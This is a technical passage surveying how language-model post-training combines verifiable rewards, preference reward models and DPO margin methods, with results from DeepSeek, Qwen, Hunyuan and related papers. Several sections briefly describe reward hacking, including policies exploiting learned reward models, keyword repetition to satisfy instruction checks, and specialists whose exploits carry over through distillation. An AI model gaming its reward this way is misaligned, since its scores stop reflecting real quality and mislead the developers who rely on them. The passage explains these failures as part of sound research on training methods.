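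In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn preferences into the kind of score a verifier gives. They trained a judge model that reads two pieces of writing, writes a critique and scores each piece from 0 to 10. For every prompt, the trainer picks one of the policy's own responses at random as a reference. Responses that beat the reference get +1 and the rest get -1, and the trainer uses this number directly as the advantage. If the judge is consistent, the third-best response in a group of eight beats five of the others and loses to two, so its advantage averaged across the possible references is $(5-2)/7 = +0.43$. Only the ranking matters, so one extreme score can't dominate the batch. But even when all eight responses are almost equally good, they still get advantages of +1 and -1.

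A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on creative writing improved more steadily, as measured by an evaluation reward model, than one trained with an ordinary preference reward. Jia and colleagues suggest that the same approach could put mathematics and writing into a single framework, but they used this judge only for writing.

### Training on mathematics, chat or both

Lanchantin and colleagues tested joint and sequential training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics problems, they checked responses against reference answers using a verifier that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For chat prompts, they used real users' opening messages to ChatGPT and scored the responses with an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B.

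The joint run on mathematics and chat used online DPO, in which the trainer samples responses from the current model, forms preference pairs and applies the DPO loss. For mathematics, the trainer paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, it paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The loss depends only on which response in a pair is preferred, so the different scales of the two rewards don't matter. The trainer had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts because their responses were all correct or all wrong, so the run used 100,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 chat prompts to compensate.

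The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, both in percent, and the score on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
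| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points. Joint training avoided this loss and scored nearly as well on mathematics as training on mathematics alone. It also beat chat training alone on Arena-Hard, although its lead on AlpacaEval is small enough to be due to chance. Training on mathematics alone gave the best score on both mathematics tests, which contradicts a caption in which Lanchantin and colleagues write that the combined models beat the single-task models on all four benchmarks.

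The order of the stages made a large difference. Training on chat and then mathematics preserved the model's chat ability and achieved most of the possible gain on MATH-500. In the reverse order, the mathematics training left no visible benefit, and the model ended up 14 points below where it started. For a developer who wants both abilities, chat then mathematics is clearly the better of these two sequences.

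It is less clear why mathematics training improved the chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that it did so because the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding questions. However, mathematics training added only 4 points to the original model's AlpacaEval score but 9 to the chat-trained model's, so this may not be the full explanation.

The comparison also changes the amount of chat data. The first chat stage used 1,000 prompts, while the chat stage that followed mathematics used 100,000, so some of the lead of 78.8 over 62.8 on AlpacaEval may come from the extra data. The damage to mathematics doesn't depend on the larger dataset, since 1,000 prompts were enough to cause it.

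The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. For the combined runs, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest average of the verifier's reward and the length-normalised preference reward. Preference rewards have arbitrary units, so this average could favour a checkpoint that was better at chat but worse at mathematics.

All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO also discards the size of each reward, so the experiment can't show whether PPO would train as smoothly on the same mixture.

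### DeepSeek-R1 and preference rewards in the last 400 steps

Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, went through preference training with DPO before RLVR. DeepSeek's recipes from the same period either mixed preference rewards with verifiable ones or introduced preferences late.

DeepSeek-V3's developers used rules to check boxed answers to mathematics problems and a compiler to run tests on programming exercises. A reward model scored everything else. For questions with a free-form reference answer, it judged whether the response matched the reference. For creative writing, it scored the response using only the question and the response itself. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the developers included written reasoning in the reward model's training data to reduce reward hacking.

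DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero without preference rewards, using only mathematics, coding and logic problems (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The developers left out learned reward models because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and retraining a reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly on writing and general questions.

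To build R1 itself, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning. They sampled responses from the resulting model, kept the good ones and used them in another round of fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts this dataset at about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. A second stage of reinforcement learning used both rules and reward models.

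DeepSeek's team writes the reward for this second stage as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The first two of the three terms in this sum apply to different prompts, so no single response receives all three scores. Rules score the responses to reasoning problems. Each general prompt comes from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the matching reward model scores the response, with a format reward added. The language term applies to both kinds of prompts.

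The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset to limit length bias. They trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the final answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer.

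The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400. They found that longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the run they plot, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. The plot supports limiting preference training, though it doesn't show that 400 steps is the right limit. Mathematics performance declined similarly in the chat-only run of Lanchantin and colleagues.

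### Rewarding a consistent language

DeepSeek's remedy for language mixing is a simple rule-based reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 words are Chinese in reasoning that should be in English, the language reward is 0.97, which the trainer adds directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a correct answer with a fifth of its words in the wrong language gets 1.8 in total and a wrong answer entirely in English gets 1.0, so correctness matters more. But when the answers in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, normalisation can make even the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 count as much as a large one, as it does with small differences in length. This probably makes the language reward more effective than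 its small range suggests.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of text in the target language stayed stable during training with the reward but fell steadily without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The rule is crude because it penalizes a foreign word regardless of why it is there. If a user asks in English about a Chinese poem, quoting the poem in the reasoning lowers the reward. The rule also measures only language, not clarity, so the policy's reasoning could be entirely in English and still be hard to follow.

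### Specialists in place of a mixed stage

DeepSeek-V3.2 still had a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. It typically needed more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to reach the same quality, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists among the model's weaknesses. For the next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes training more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own fine-tuning, prompts and rewards. The team used GRPO for the specialists, with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort, then combined the specialists into one model through *on-policy distillation*.

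In on-policy distillation, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that a specialist would assign at each point. If $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

This is closely related to training on the specialists' rewards. Suppose a specialist has reached the ideal policy $\pi^*$ for its reward $r$ under a KL penalty. Substituting the formula for that policy gives

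$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta \log Z,$$

where $Z$ doesn't depend on the model in training. Making the left side smaller is therefore the same as raising the reward minus the KL penalty. Real specialists only approximate the ideal, but the formula shows that distillation can pursue each reward without calculating it.

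The practical advantage is that the final stage doesn't have to combine a test result with a judge's score. Its training signal always comes from token probabilities, and is available even when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail. The developers say this practically avoids the loss of performance they associate with mixed reinforcement learning. But they have to train and run more than ten large models, and if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, distillation passes that behavior on to the final model.

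DeepSeek-V4 also drops conventional preference reward models. It uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses rubrics, which list criteria for a good response, and a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in text before scoring the response against them. The policy itself serves as this reward model and is also trained to judge through reinforcement learning. The paper reports robust scores with little human annotation. However, a policy may overlook the same faults when it judges as when it writes, so a separate evaluator would be a useful check.

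### Qwen3, Hunyuan and Rufus-Air

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of reasoning training with rule-based rewards and a general stage that covers more than 20 tasks, including tool calls. The general stage has three kinds of reward:

- Rules score tasks such as instruction following and output format.
- A language model compares the response with a reference answer, so a correct response in an unexpected format doesn't fail.
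- A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses that have no reference answer.

The Qwen team's claim that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking is too optimistic for instruction following, as the flower-shop answer with its repeated keywords shows.

Two later Qwen reports describe only two kinds of reward. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that also handles audio and video, rules score mathematics, coding and instruction following. A judge scores the other tasks, using a reference answer where one exists. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses a similar division for a model that takes images. The developers also wanted general reinforcement learning to correct false assumptions left over from fine-tuning, but ordinary prompts triggered these too rarely for that to be efficient, so they built a dedicated dataset.

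Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much finer division, with 16 subtopics and more than 30 scoring services in the general stage. For objective questions about a text, a model checks consistency with the answer, while for subjective ones, a generative reward model compares responses. For prompts with complicated instructions, tools extract the constraints and check whether the response meets them, while critic and reward models assess the response more generally. Knowledge questions use both detectors for made-up facts and models of user experience. Using so many scorers can match the reward closely to each task, but each scorer may have its own errors for the policy to exploit.

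*Rufus-Air* (September 2026) uses separate stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and search, each with its own rewards, and applies a preference reward model only after the search stage. The developers added the preference stage partly because responses had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they included a linear length penalty in the preference reward. They also found that the reward model's scores were noisy and that a higher score didn't always mean a better response.

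The developers kept instruction-following and agent tasks out of this stage because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met complicated constraints. Bhaskar and colleagues reported results consistent with this decision. They fine-tuned four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on examples with written reasoning, then trained them on chat prompts with a preference reward. The preference training raised average chat scores by 16 to 25 points but changed scores on IFBench, which measures how well models follow precise constraints, by only -2.7 to +0.7 points.

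Developers can also change the mix of rewards gradually. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), language models construct a separate reward for each prompt, and the weight on the overall quality score falls steadily over about 800 training steps. This is roughly the reverse of R1's training, which adds general judgements of quality at the end.

### The recipes compared

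The table lists the main reward for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Other tasks | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Verifier | Preference pairs, through DPO | Preferences, then verifier |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules and tests | Helpfulness and safety reward models | Rules first; reward models in the last 400 steps |
| Qwen3 | Rules, or a judge with a reference answer | Preference reward model | Reasoning, then general tasks |
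| Hunyuan-A13B | Consistency model, constraint checks | Generative and other reward models | One general stage for 16 subtopics |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | Generative reward model with rubrics | Separate specialists, then distillation |
| Rufus-Air | Outcome rewards | Preference reward model with a length penalty | Separate stages, preferences last |

R1 and Rufus-Air both finish with a preference reward, although that order erased the mathematics gains of Lanchantin's model. R1 is less at risk of this loss because its preference training is short and rules still score reasoning problems in the same stage. The joint run on Llama suggests that keeping those problems in the mixture helps a great deal. Rufus-Air's final stage is closer to the sequence that erased the gains, but it may not have the same effect because the model, reward model and length penalty are all different.

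These recipes are hard to rank by their results because the models also differ in size, data and starting ability. The developers agree on using rules or tests where an answer is easy to check, but disagree about what should score the remaining tasks. DeepSeek switched from a conventional reward model to a generative one within about a year and a half, which suggests that the question is far from settled.

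Closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI has described its rule-based safety rewards and how it multiplied helpfulness and safety scores for GPT-5, but its papers don't give the full set of rewards for the released models, the share of prompts each reward scores, or the order of the training stages. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mixes rewards from tests and preferences in one stage, separates them as Rufus-Air does, or trains specialists first.

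## What DPO can take in from stored responses

DPO can use test results, toxicity scores and other auxiliary rewards even though it never samples a response. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) write in *Unified Preference Optimization* that DPO "lacks the ability to directly incorporate arbitrary (non-differentiable) objectives", but their derivation contains most of the steps needed to put such a score into the DPO loss.

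### An auxiliary reward becomes a margin

Let the total reward be $r_p(x,y) + w\,a(x,y)$, where $r_p$ is the preference reward, $a$ is an auxiliary reward and $w$ is its weight. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_p(x,y) + w\,a(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the preference reward gives

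$$r_p(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big] - w\,a(x,y).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' preference rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in that difference because both responses answer the same prompt. We write $d_\theta$ for the term inside the sigmoid in the ordinary DPO loss, which is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$, all multiplied by $\beta$.

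The loss for a pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\Big(d_\theta - w\,\big[a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The auxiliary reward has become a *margin*, a fixed number that the trainer subtracts from $d_\theta$, so it needs no derivative. The developer runs the tests or the classifier once on each stored response, saves the results, and can later try a different $w$ without rerunning them. When both responses have the same auxiliary score, the margin is zero and the pair trains the policy exactly as in ordinary DPO.

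### The two date parsers again

In the earlier example, program A explains itself well and fails its tests, while program B is terse and passes. A's preference reward is higher by 0.5 and its test reward is lower by 2. With $w = 1$, the ideal policy has $d_\theta = 0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ for A over B, which is also the difference between the total rewards of 0.4 and 1.9 under PPO. Both methods therefore aim to favour the working program by the same amount. (At $\beta = 0.05$, this means raising the odds of B against A by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, so real training would stop far short.)

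DPO can find this target only if the labels reveal how strongly raters prefer A. Suppose a share $p$ of raters choose A, and write $m$ for the margin, here -2. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(d_\theta - m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(m - d_\theta),$$

and it is smallest at

$$d_\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + m.$$

When the preference difference is 0.5, about 62% of raters choose A, which gives the target of -1.5. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses ordinary DPO with an average loss of this kind, which weights each pair by how often it was compared.

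Most datasets have a single label per pair. If that label favours A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d_\theta + 2)$, which keeps falling as $d_\theta$ rises, so $d_\theta$ has no finite target. The table compares several ways of labelling the same two programs. The last column is $p - \sigma(-m)$, the strength of the push towards A at the start of training, when $d_\theta = 0$. A negative value means a push towards B.

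| Labels | Margin from tests | Target for $d_\theta$ | Initial push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% choose A | None | +0.5 | +0.12 |
| 62% choose A | -2 | -1.5 | -0.26 |
| One label, for A | None | None | +0.50 |
| One label, for A | -2 | None | +0.12 |
| Coin flips | -2 | -2 | -0.38 |
| One label, for B, because it passes | None | None | -0.50 |

With one label for A, the test result weakens the push towards the broken program but can't reverse it. Raising $w$ to 5 would shrink the push to 0.00005, so the trainer would effectively ignore the pair. Badrinath and colleagues make this objection to margin methods in general, and they are right about a single pair with one label. But the same weights handle the many similar pairs in a dataset. If raters prefer the well-explained broken program in 62 of 100 similar cases, the other 38 labels provide the frequency information that a single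 label lacks. A developer with a reward model can also estimate the frequency directly as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ and use it as $p$.

### Choosing the pairs by their scores

Most developers who want to use test results in DPO take the simpler route in the table's last row and label pairs by those results. They sample several programs per problem, run them, and pair one that passes with one that fails. Lanchantin and colleagues built their mathematics pairs this way with a verifier, and Pyatkin and colleagues did the same with checks on word counts and formats. Developers can also label pairs with a toxicity classifier, marking the response with the lower toxicity score as preferred.

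This method also lets the developer choose which pairs are ranked by the preference reward. Suppose two programs pass the tests, with preference scores of 0.9 and 1.6, and two fail, with scores of 1.4 and 0.2. Pairing every pass with every failure gives four pairs. The developer can add a fifth that prefers the higher-scoring of the two passing programs, and leave out the pair of failures. A failing program with a high preference score is then never the preferred response. If the two rewards are added together in GRPO, training makes such a program more likely whenever the whole group fails.

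If every program passes or every program fails, the tests provide no preference pair. With eight attempts per problem and a pass rate of 25%, this happens for about 10% of problems. At a pass rate of 5% it happens for 66%, and at 1% for 92%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward also gets no training signal from these groups, but it may return to a hard problem and sample new responses after the policy has improved, which DPO can't do with a fixed file of responses.

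When all the responses are correct, a different score can still rank them. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on past AIME problems. They discarded wrong and truncated answers, scored the rest using the model's token probabilities, and paired the highest-scoring response to each problem with the lowest. One score measured the model's confidence. The other favoured responses in which the model's uncertainty varied a lot overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. As a control, they paired correct responses at random. They also used the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning, with equal weights as the control. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

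| Score | DPO | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Control | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Confidence | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Uncertainty pattern | 29.0 | 29.5 |

In DPO, pairs chosen by the uncertainty score beat random pairs by 1.25 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.90 to 3.47, so the difference could be due to chance. In weighted fine-tuning, the gain was 1.93 points, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.44. Random pairs, whose labels are unrelated to quality, scored 1.87 points above the untrained model, which is more than the uncertainty score added in DPO. Pairs chosen by confidence did worse than random pairs, even though a language-model judge rated the reasoning selected by confidence above randomly chosen correct reasoning. A score that selects responses a judge prefers may therefore still produce poor training pairs.

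### MODPO

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses the margin in a training method called Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). Zhou, Liu and colleagues wanted to produce models for users with different priorities, such as more helpfulness or more caution, without running reinforcement learning for each one.

MODPO needs one dataset of preference pairs and a scorer for every other objective. The developer can train those scorers or download them. With one extra objective and weights that sum to 1, the total reward is $w_p r_p + (1-w_p)\,a$ and the loss is

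$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_p}\, d_\theta - \frac{1-w_p}{w_p}\,\big[a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)\big]\right).$$

This is the earlier formula, rescaled. With equal weights ($w_p = 0.5$), the trainer doubles $d_\theta$ and subtracts the full difference in $a$, which is the same as using $w = 1$ and twice the $\beta$ in the earlier formula.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For safety, they used 10,000 examples with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. For long answers to questions, they combined human preferences with scores for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, which came from labels that mark particular kinds of error. For each combination of objectives, they trained a series of models with different weights and compared the trade-offs with those from reinforcement learning on the same objectives. MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with about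 a third of the computation. The scorers in these experiments were learned models, but the loss does not require this, so a test suite could also supply $a$.

MODPO can work without any preferences. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dataset with random labels is enough, because random labels add an objective that has no effect on the trained model. In the coin-flip row of the table, half of the labels favour each response, so the preference log-odds are zero and the target for $d_\theta$ is the margin. DPO can therefore train on a test score alone, provided the labels are random and there are enough of them to average out.

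### Offsets and what a ranking throws away

A pair says which response scored higher and nothing about how much higher. A program that passes all 20 tests gets the same label against one that passes 19 as against one that passes none. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, restore some of the lost information. Their method, ODPO, uses

$$-\log \sigma(d_\theta - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big),$$

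where $s$ is a score, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference counts. The loss has the same form as MODPO's, but the offset has a different job. In MODPO the margin comes from a second objective and may oppose the label. In ODPO the score usually agrees with the label, so the offset asks for a wider gap when one response is much better.

Suppose a toxicity classifier labels two pairs of responses, giving toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the first pair and 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. Ordinary DPO starts with a push of 0.50 on both pairs. If $\alpha = 1$ and $f$ leaves the difference unchanged, the offsets are 0.8 and 0.1, and the pushes become 0.69 and 0.52. With one label per pair, DPO still has no finite target, so the offset mainly changes how strongly and for how long each pair pushes the policy.

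Amini and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to create the pairs, and steered a model away from toxic text in a similar way. They trained many versions with each method and kept the *Pareto front*, the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. For sentiment, ODPO produced every model on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. For toxicity, it produced every model on the front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000. The same classifiers supplied the offsets and measured the results, so these two experiments show that offsets help DPO raise a given score but don't show whether readers would prefer the text. In a summarisation experiment, where human ratings set the offsets, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did.

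Researchers have since proposed several other sources for the margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) treats ODPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) as cases of one loss with a target margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) distinguishes the explicit margin, which a reward model assigns to a pair, from the implicit margin $d_\theta$ in the policy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and takes the policy's margin on the weaker pair as the reference for the stronger one. The trainer has to hold that reference fixed, because the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

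The sign of the margin is easy to get wrong. *DPO-F+* (2025), which trains a model to give developers feedback on code repairs, adds a frozen reward model's score to the policy's score where the derivation subtracts it. If $\lambda$ is the weight on that score, the target for $d_\theta$ becomes the preference log-odds minus $\lambda$ times the reward difference. The effect is probably mild because the reward model learned from the same pairs. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an accurate reward model, a target of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25, and the policy learns less from pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. Adding a test result in the same way would do more harm. The target for the broken program A over program B would be $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, so DPO would favour the broken program more strongly than it does without the tests.

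### A length penalty inside DPO

Length-regularised DPO is the case in which the auxiliary reward is minus the number of tokens. If each token costs $\lambda$, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(d_\theta + \lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The added term reduces a pair's effect on the model when the preferred response is longer, because the term is then positive, and increases that effect when the preferred response is shorter.

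Suppose 62% of raters prefer a 300-token answer to a 200-token one. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the length penalty of 0.5 cancels the preference, and the target for $d_\theta$ is zero. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the target is -0.5, so training favours the shorter answer. As with a linear penalty in PPO, padding and necessary explanation receive the same penalty per token. If raters always choose the longer answer, the penalty only slows the growth in length.

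A length penalty is one of the better uses of stored responses, because the developer can measure length exactly without tests or a classifier. But the penalty covers only the lengths found in those responses. If the longest stored answer has 600 tokens and the trained policy starts to write answers of 1,500, the data has no pair comparing those two lengths.

### Toxicity and reading level without pairs

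Badrinath and colleagues, whose method was originally called Hybrid Preference Optimization, derive the margin and then train in another way. They keep a preference loss and add a term that imitates stored responses, with more weight on those that have high auxiliary scores:

$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\Big], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

The trainer maximises this term. $R$ is the auxiliary reward, and $V$ is a small network's prediction of it from the prompt. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 5, a response with an advantage of +0.1 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with -0.5 gets 0.08. The term weights each response separately according to the size of its score, so it can favour a response that raters rejected. But the weights are always positive, so the trainer imitates a toxic response less but never directly lowers its probability.

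The auxiliary reward combined a safety score, weighted 0.95, with a reading-level score, weighted 0.05. The safety score was 1 minus the highest of six probabilities from toxic-bert, which cover toxicity, obscenity, threats and similar faults. The reading-level score gave full credit to text at or below a fourth-grade level, none at ninth grade or above, and proportional credit in between. The team used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for the preference loss, which trains a model on single responses labelled good or bad.

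The table gives averages over five Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's preferred response. The violations column covers the 10% of prompts most likely to lead to unsafe text. It counts how often the model's response scored at least 0.001 worse than the preferred response across the six categories.

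| Training | Win rate | Safety violations | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.1 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 8.7 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.7 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | 29.4% | 37.1% | 8.3 |
| Unified method | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |

The unified method had fewer safety violations than every alternative, which is a strong result. The reading result is weaker because the method's average is well below KTO's but only 0.1 of a grade below the supervised model's, which is within the margin of error. Much of the reading improvement over KTO may come from the imitation term, which keeps the model close to the stored responses. The main comparison doesn't include a run with KTO and an unweighted imitation term, which would show how much the auxiliary scores add.

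MODPO did little better than DPO here, and Badrinath and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, fewer than 5% of the stored responses were unsafe, so most pairs had almost no safety difference on which to base a margin. Second, the preferred response was the less safe one in 22% of pairs and the less readable one in 54%, and in those pairs a margin can only weaken the training toward the worse response. The small weight on reading level may also have contributed. A drop from ninth to fourth grade changes $R$ by 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 log-odds moves a 50% preference to only 51%, so the margin would need a large multiplier to have much effect.

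These experiments compare offline methods with one another. The PPO in the table is a variant that trains on stored responses, and the team left out ordinary PPO because sampling from the larger models could take weeks.

### An argument that pairs are not enough

Badrinath and colleagues also offer a proof that binary preferences are inadequate. Ranking $n$ responses by comparing them in pairs takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons in the worst case, while $n$ scores describe the same ranking. Learning a developer's exact ranking of every response to every prompt therefore requires a larger dataset with pairwise comparisons than with scores.

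The arithmetic about sorting is correct, but it has little bearing on whether DPO can use auxiliary rewards. Ranking eight responses takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, against eight scores, so collecting pairs takes more work but is still possible. The bound also applies only when the ranking has to be found by asking which of two responses is better. A developer with a test suite already has the scores, and can sort eight responses and record the ranking in seven neighbouring pairs. MODPO and ODPO put the scores into the loss, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

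The proof also covers every response a model could write. No dataset of pairs or scores comes close to that, so both kinds of training rely on the network to generalise from a tiny sample. A program that computes the reward could score any of the missing responses, but only if the trainer runs it on them. This is a reason to sample new responses during training, and it applies equally to the offline method that Badrinath and colleagues propose.

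### Responses that are not in the file

DPO adjusts the relative probabilities of stored responses but doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes. As Gopalan and colleagues note, DPO can make a preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose program B is preferred to program A, both start with a probability of 0.02, and training lowers B to 0.01 and A to 0.001. The loss improves because B is now ten times as likely as A, but the lost 0.029 of probability has moved to programs that nobody tested. Those programs might work, or they might fail in a way that the stored ones never did. PPO would sample some of them and run the tests.

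Even perfect labels on the stored pairs don't guarantee an improvement. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a real network can't adjust each response's probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO fits them by raising the parameter, which lowers the probability of the best response. With $\beta = 10$ and only those comparisons, the average reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97, although every label follows the true preferences. PPO on the same rewards would lower the parameter instead. The influence of a test result in DPO can therefore depend on which pairs the developer stored, as well as on $w$.

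Gopalan and colleagues propose a corrected method, AuxDPO, which matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in their experiments. The "Aux" refers to extra variables in the loss, not to auxiliary rewards.

Tool use adds a further difficulty because a stored rollout contains only the results of calls an earlier model made. In RLEF, for example, the second program responds to the test results of the first. If DPO teaches the policy to write a different first program, the stored data has no test results for it and no example of how to repair it. The same problem arises when the policy learns to send a new search query. DPO can still compare whole stored rollouts by their final scores, with the tool's text left out of the log-probabilities.

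Developers can reduce these problems by regularly replacing the stored responses with new ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), which studies models that call tools they don't need, describes a form of DPO that samples new pairs from the latest policy each round. The loss stays the same, but developers have to run the tools and scorers again every round. If each round lasts only one batch, the method is online DPO.

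## Experiments that compare offline and online training on the same reward

PPO and ordinary DPO use different loss functions. PPO also trains on responses the current policy has just generated, while DPO trains on stored ones. When PPO outperforms DPO, either difference could be the reason. A developer with a test suite can keep DPO and run the tests on new responses if the stored responses are the problem, but needs another algorithm if the problem is the DPO loss.

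### Two comparisons from 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama models on programming problems with test results as the only reward. Under PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they paired correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset. They also tried iterative DPO, which samples new programs from a model and uses the tests to label them.

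The table gives results in percent for the 34-billion-parameter model. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, checks them against the public tests and submits 10. On APPS, it gets five attempts.

| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.2 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| DPO, stored programs | 0.0 | not run | not run |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 | 34.2 | 3.7 |
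| PPO | 22.4 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

After one pass through the stored pairs, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues use a small example to explain how this can happen. A reference model writes two responses equally often and never writes a third. The only stored pair ranks the first response above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second response has a probability of zero, even if the policy writes the third 90% of the time. Under PPO, the KL penalty for writing the third response would be infinite.

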